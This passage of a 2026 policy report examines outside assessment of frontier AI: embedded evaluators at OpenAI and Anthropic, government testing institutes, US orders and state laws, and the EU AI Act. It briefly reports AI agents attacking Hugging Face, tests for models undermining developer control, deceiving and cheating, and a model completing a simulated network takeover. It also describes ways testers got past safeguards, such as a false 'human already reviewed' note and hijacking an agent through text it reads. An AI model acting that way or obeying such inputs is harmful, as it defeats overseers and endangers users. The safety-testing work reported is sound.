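OpenAI announced its scheme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work among four organisations:

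- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again, after finding new weaknesses there during a three-week exercise that it published in October.
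- Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The terms vary among the four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the most detailed terms.

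| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six from Apollo Research, plus staff from the other three |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | A separate assignment for each organisation |
| What they can see | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the assignment |
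| Payment | METR takes no payment for its assessments but uses free tokens | Transluce takes none, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it | Assessors disclose conflicts and accept cooling-off periods, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
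| Veto | None | None over Transluce's report as a whole, but it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can tell readers when redactions matter | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a board committee |
| Disclosing limits | METR can say whether its findings depend on redacted material | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

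Transluce faces a serious restriction on internal-only models. It can examine at least one, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has released. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in that model's successor, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the companies that the successor might attack.

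Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But embedded assessors are valuable partly because they can hear about problems that nobody wrote down, and those are the hardest to confirm from another source. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

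Employees also have to be willing to talk to assessors. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, an accusation they deny. Their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor, even in conversations the company has approved.

### Altman's pledge of employee-level access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of this pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce, which is part of the program, writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI will decide on each request for more access.

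Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and credited OpenAI for inviting them voluntarily. But he thought OpenAI had retreated from Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House accord on outside evaluation, which it had also signed, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

OpenAI describes the scheme as a first phase. It says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Altman said on the day of the announcement that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable". Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

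Limited access exposes fewer secrets, and four specialist groups may examine their own subjects better than one general team could. But assessors with fixed assignments are less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to assign. For example, Anthropic failed to run filters on its feedback platforms. A team reviewing only tests for deception would have had no reason to look there, while an assessor with an employee's access might have noticed the failure.

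Goodfire's role is also less independent than the others'. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement closely resembled contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might receive another offer has more reason to please OpenAI than a nonprofit does.

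### How the schemes compare with the GovAI proposal

In September researchers led by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommended that embedded assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter (Charnock et al.). They also recommended that assessors see what the company's own risk staff or senior alignment researchers see, and that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request.

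Anthropic's scheme comes closer on continuity and access than OpenAI's, which consists of fixed pilots with more work to follow. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure, provided that serious incidents trigger further investigation, but they don't consider them equivalent to continuous assessment. The July attack on Hugging Face ended less than a week after the first message on the main message board, so the whole episode could easily fall between two reviews.

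METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic between 20 October and 5 November, well ahead of a quarterly schedule. It had begun all three before Anthropic announced the new access, so the pace may not last. Apollo Research plans two public reports from its four months at OpenAI. These would also meet the quarterly standard, but only while the pilot lasts.

The proposal is to scrutinize three areas of internal AI use: alignment, the monitoring of agents, and the security controls that restrict what agents can do. OpenAI's assignments mostly concern the first two, although its agents reached Hugging Face partly because security controls failed.

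OpenAI's terms are more specific about escalation. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. Because the committee receives the unredacted findings, at least one body above the company's management can compare them with the public version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the Long-Term Benefit Trust play the same role at Anthropic. They also want the company to make a senior employee responsible for responding to the findings and to publish a plan for acting on them.

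In the longer term, they want assessors to be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. A dispute in Britain shows how far this is from current practice. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment of its research speed. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off".

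Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something may not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. This is hard to answer on Anthropic's stated grounds, because giving the report to a committee that kept it secret would not help any competitor. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but then the two sides should be discussing how to store and read the report securely.

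Both schemes allow redactions. The proposal would too, as long as the right is narrow and the company can't use it to hide an unfavourable finding. Apollo Research's terms explicitly include the second condition. It is harder to judge whether a redaction right is narrow in practice. For the assessment that Byrne requested, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

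### Whether closeness compromises judgement

The access that helps embedded assessors understand a company may also make them reluctant to criticise it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

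METR's own accounts point to a more specific pressure, its need for the companies' cooperation. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR disclosed that wanting to maintain good relationships had affected some of its decisions. It let companies leave silently and objected to relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

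During the Hugging Face investigation, METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators' work but would not call it truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

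This concern goes beyond protecting METR, because the public learns less about the next incident if companies stop inviting investigators. But the same argument applies equally to every investigation, and an assessor who always accepts it will never publish anything that a company strongly dislikes.

The assessors have protected their independence mainly by keeping company money out of their work. METR relies on donations and discloses any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic or OpenAI. It accepts free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Donations can't entirely replace this access, because donors can't supply a company's internal models or records.

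The assessors also publish the conditions they work under. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, following a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research considers the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement. These disclosures let readers give less weight to a finding when the assessor could not investigate properly. They help less with self-censorship, because readers can't tell which criticisms an assessor chose to leave out.

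METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic's report did not adequately support one of its claims and, later, that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company had said they were below. These findings are good evidence that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public, although Anthropic had allowed their publication and METR did not conclude in either case that the models were too dangerous to use.

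Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies and assessors agree in advance on access and legal protections for the assessors. That would make it more embarrassing for a company to end an assessment after a bad report, but a voluntary agreement can't guarantee that the company will sign another one.

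## Government testing and American plans for independent assessment

A government can legally require AI companies to accept outside testing, but Britain and the United States have mostly asked companies to accept it voluntarily. Their testing institutes get better access than most outsiders, but neither can stop a release. In June 2026 the American government did force two models off the market, but it used a trade power unrelated to testing.

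### The British and American testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. No statute requires companies to submit models to either body, and both work under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. According to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI review their models before release.

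Government testers can get deep access to a company's systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the British institute attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could use versions of the model with some guardrails removed, read internal policies and switch off individual safeguards, so they could tell which layer had stopped a request. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

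CAISI tested the same product for ordinary security flaws and found two new ones. OpenAI had thought they were harmless because of other protections. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks an AI agent through the text it reads. About half of CAISI's attempts succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

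Both institutes also attacked Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reports that the institutes got past one filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that weakness.

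In each case the institute told the company privately, and the company described the problem after dealing with it. This order makes sense because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But readers learn mainly about the findings that companies fixed and were willing to discuss, and can't tell how many others a company received and chose not to fix.

The British institute also publishes its own results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that worked on a wide range of biological requests for one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The institute did not name the two models, so readers cannot use the figures to choose between products.

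The institute was more specific in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It had built a simulated company network in which a full takeover required 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The network also had nobody defending it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

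CAISI has published its most detailed results about models it can test without permission. In September 2025 it evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but had published few of them in detail.

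### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most capable models. Roll Call (2026) reported that he directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks for deciding which models were powerful enough to be covered. They were then to design a scheme under which companies could submit those models for review.

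Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, explains that the benchmarking is classified and measures advanced cyber abilities. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

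An earlier draft of the order would have had companies share models between 14 and 90 days before release, techyes reports, citing The New York Times. The final order cut the maximum to 30 days and removed the minimum, so a company that shares its model only a day or two in advance still takes part. Researchers led by GovAI found that evaluators given three weeks can usually identify only the obvious problems, and even the full 30 days is not much longer.

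The threshold is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still fall outside the scheme if it was only moderately good at hacking.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that Trump's order encourages companies to give early access but does not require it, and explicitly disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing. The government also cannot use the scheme to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

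### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration did not publish the framework that sets out how these reviews work. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for it. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress and included groups for consumers, fair housing and voice actors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that early access gives the government power to restrict what the public can use, so the public should know the rules. It also warned that smaller and open-source developers would be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies knew what the government expected. The letter added that Congress needed to see the framework before writing laws on the same subject.

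The signatories accepted that some of the AI testing framework might have to stay secret for confidentiality or national security. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government's secrecy is easiest to understand for the tests themselves. A published list of hacking tasks would let companies train their models to pass the tests, and might show foreign intelligence services which attacks American agencies worry about. Companies that volunteer can also get certain confidentiality protections, without which they would be less willing to share an unreleased model.

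Neither reason justifies keeping the whole framework secret. The government could withhold every test question and still publish who decides whether the framework applies to a model, how long a review lasts, what a company may do if it disagrees, and what happens when testers find something serious. The rules for banks are public, even though supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential.

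### When export controls became a licence

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could get a model withdrawn without the scheme. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including its own non-American staff. The institute says Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

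The reported cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards, and news of it had eventually reached the White House. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has watched a competitor lose its two best models for 19 days has a strong reason to join a voluntary review and do as the reviewers ask, regardless of what the June order says. OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

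These measures differ from an ordinary licence. Export law restricts foreigners, so a company that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans. The government acted after the models were on the market rather than refusing permission beforehand. One order and one request are also not much of a pattern. But these differences do little to reassure developers. They face a similar risk of losing access to the market without knowing what would count as passing, whereas a licence applicant usually knows the criteria, gets a decision and can appeal.

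Those who relied on the two models, such as a hospital in Canada or a programmer in Ohio, had even less say. They were not parties to the dispute, and the government owed them no explanation.

The episode does show one advantage of government power. After somebody outside Anthropic found a serious weakness, a public body could act on it without waiting for the company to agree. METR can publish its objections but can't withdraw a model. It is harder to judge whether the government was right to act, because the public has not seen the evidence or the standard that officials applied.

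### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration returned to persuasion on September 29, when Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document about how the companies would police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to adopt his new name for AI, "super intelligence."

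Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
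- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with outside auditors who can reach the board without going through management. This is better than having safety staff who answer only to executives with a launch date to meet. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

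The words "as intended" matter because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical provider, signs the accord and hires an auditor to check its chatbot's filter. Larch designed the filter to stop 98 of every 100 forbidden requests, and the auditor confirms that it does. The filter is operating as intended, even though a persistent user will probably still get a forbidden request through. An auditor who may only compare the filter with Larch's design does not assess whether that design is too weak.

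The signatories also left the auditor's role almost entirely undefined. They set no qualifications, no minimum access, no limit on financial ties and no duty to publish, and they did not choose between an auditor and an evaluator. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessors as meeting the accord, but another company could meet it with a short contract and a confidential letter to the board.

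Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Proposed professional standards could provide an answer if the companies adopted them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement, and the signatories named no penalty for breaking it. They acknowledged that it might later make sense to make the measures law. A company that advertised an audit it never had might still be held liable under general American law against deceiving consumers, but this is a weak substitute for requiring audits.

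### Auditors by 31 December

The accord set no dates. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models. On 3 December the task force met the accord's six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on a timetable.

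| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but would then be judging its own advice.

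The wording has also shifted since September, when the companies promised an assessment of whether their controls worked. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the internal team and the external auditor are both there "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuous work, which would be a bigger job than a single assessment, and nobody has said which of the two is required.

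*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards. That could give auditors common criteria and make it harder for a company to choose a lenient standard. The criteria would still come from the companies under audit, unless people outside the industry had real voting power.

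### State laws and federal bills

Binding American rules on frontier AI come mainly from the states, and they require companies to disclose outside assessment more than to undergo it.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess that risk. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so, but the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

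California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. An early version of SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, does not require outside audits.

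Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. Under it, the state would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would give companies a reason to seek an audit without forcing them to. But people harmed by a badly audited system may find it harder to win compensation from a company that held a certificate.

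In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The draft Great American AI Act, which is also bipartisan, has a part on independent verification. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the draft, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

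| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies must disclose it but need not have it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No compulsory audit |
| June executive order | In force | Government testing, if the company agrees |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise by six companies | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice |
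| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Compulsory federal testing before release |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | A part on independent verification |

The White House wants to replace state AI rules with federal ones. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." The White House's national policy framework would override state AI laws without creating new regulators, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted the framework. If it did without adding a federal disclosure requirement, the country could lose even California's current disclosure rules.

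The November elections make that less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the secret review framework, or METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic, without the president's consent. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas.

Legislation is harder because bills that the current Congress has not passed lapse in January, and supporters of compulsory testing will have to start again. They will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The newsletter Transformer nevertheless judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

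### Whether the state makes a better assessor

The companies themselves make a good case for government testing. OpenAI pointed out in its June proposal for federal rules that no private company can match the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise or secure computers. This matters for the biological tests, because a nonprofit can hire excellent virologists but can't read intelligence reports about a terrorist group.

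Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, went further in December. Its paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argued that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release. Independent assessors and each developer's own staff would also test them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grew. Microsoft builds and sells AI, so it has commercial interests in how such rules turn out, but its proposal would also constrain its own most advanced models.

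Taxpayers fund a government institute, so it has no client and doesn't lose a fee when it reports bad news. This is less of an advantage under a voluntary scheme, because a company that dislikes the results can stop sharing its models. The institute then has the same reason to be tactful that METR has acknowledged in its own work. Compulsory testing would remove that reason, which is the strongest argument for requiring access by law.

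Government testing would not remove political pressure. The American government wants its companies to stay ahead of China's, and Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports. When Lutnick gave CAISI its current name in 2025, he dropped the word "safety" and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for regulation. A government assessor whose minister wants fast progress may find it as hard to recommend a delay as a company's safety team does.

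Government pressure can also target a particular company. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had tried to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over military uses of Claude. There is no evidence that the June export controls were connected with this, and the reported cause was a technical weakness. But a government can't easily prove that it treated companies alike if it publishes neither its criteria nor its evidence.

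Governments also struggle to pay for the people they need. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for a civil servant but low for a leading AI researcher. It has still attracted good staff, perhaps because they find the access interesting and the work important. Keeping them is harder, since the companies they test can offer several times as much.

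The more basic limitation is that the tests cover only some kinds of harm. When the British government renamed its institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These choices are defensible, since secret knowledge is most useful for these dangers. But the harm done by a biased hiring system will never meet such a threshold, however many applicants the system unfairly rejects.

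Clayton's task force is supposed to hear from consumers and public-interest groups, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That would give affected people a chance to say which harms the government should look for. It would not entitle an applicant rejected by software to have that software tested, or to see the results of any test already done.

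## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike American law, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets a regulator demand access to the most capable models and will give rejected job applicants some rights against employers whose software ranked them low. Both parts of the Act give outside assessors a role, but a provider can often comply without one.

### Two sets of duties

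One set of rules covers general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of work and be built into other companies' products. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic risks" (harms large enough to affect the EU as a whole), report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

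The other set covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components in products such as lifts. Others are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit or deciding who gets public benefits. Most duties fall on the system's provider, but some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as an employer that buys hiring software.

In July 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were both late. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

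| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025 |
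| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

### External evaluation under the code of practice

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but not to have outsiders do it. The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The code is voluntary, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains, and gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply.

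The code's safety and security chapter names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, including large-scale threats to fundamental rights. For each systemic risk, a company must run its own tests and use independent external evaluators, unless one of two exemptions applies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises both exemptions.

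A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the code's process. It shows this partly through similar benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. But a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. If Larch's last chatbot scored 97% on a test of hacking skills, a far more capable successor might score 98% and look much the same. Anthropic's best tests for automated research have already reached this limit.

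The other exemption is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite a reasonable search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is sensible if nobody suitable exists, but a company may also get no suitable applicants because it offers evaluators too little time or access. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would need to see what terms the company offered.

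To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and good security. They must also protect the company's confidential information. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its word probabilities, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. It also promises not to store or analyse their tests without permission.

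The code only loosely defines how much access an evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but does not explain when each applies. They proposed their three access levels, which are not part of the code, to fill this gap.

When a company releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the risks and its reasons for accepting them. The report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The company may redact it only if national security law requires it. The company must also report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The public gets at most a summary of the model report, so the code mainly helps the regulator check the company's reasoning.

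Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's list as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original signatories. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have not promised to bring in outside evaluators.

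### The Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

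The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can evaluate a model to judge compliance if the information it has obtained is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 92*).

The rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include everything the provider's own employees can reach, along with the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. Sam Altman pledged this access to outside evaluators, but OpenAI has not yet given it to them. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, which keeps the test questions secret.

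The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. The Commission may need this flexibility, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with the companies it is most likely to investigate. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

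The Commission also makes the final decision on what stays confidential in proceedings that could end in a fine. It can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe what each redaction covers. If there is an overriding interest in publishing disputed information, the Commission can do so after giving the company a week to object (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)). METR had no such remedy when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence. But the regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential.

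### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). An alert gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate a model but does not require it to. Alerts are still useful because the experts can raise a danger that neither the company nor the regulator has asked about.

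Most of the panel's members are academics. They serve renewable two-year terms and publish their interests, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models.

The AI Office may lack the staff to use its powers fully. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). One METR study, of Anthropic's research speed, occupied a small team for eleven weeks. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

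The Commission is also under political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* describes an open letter that urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

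### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

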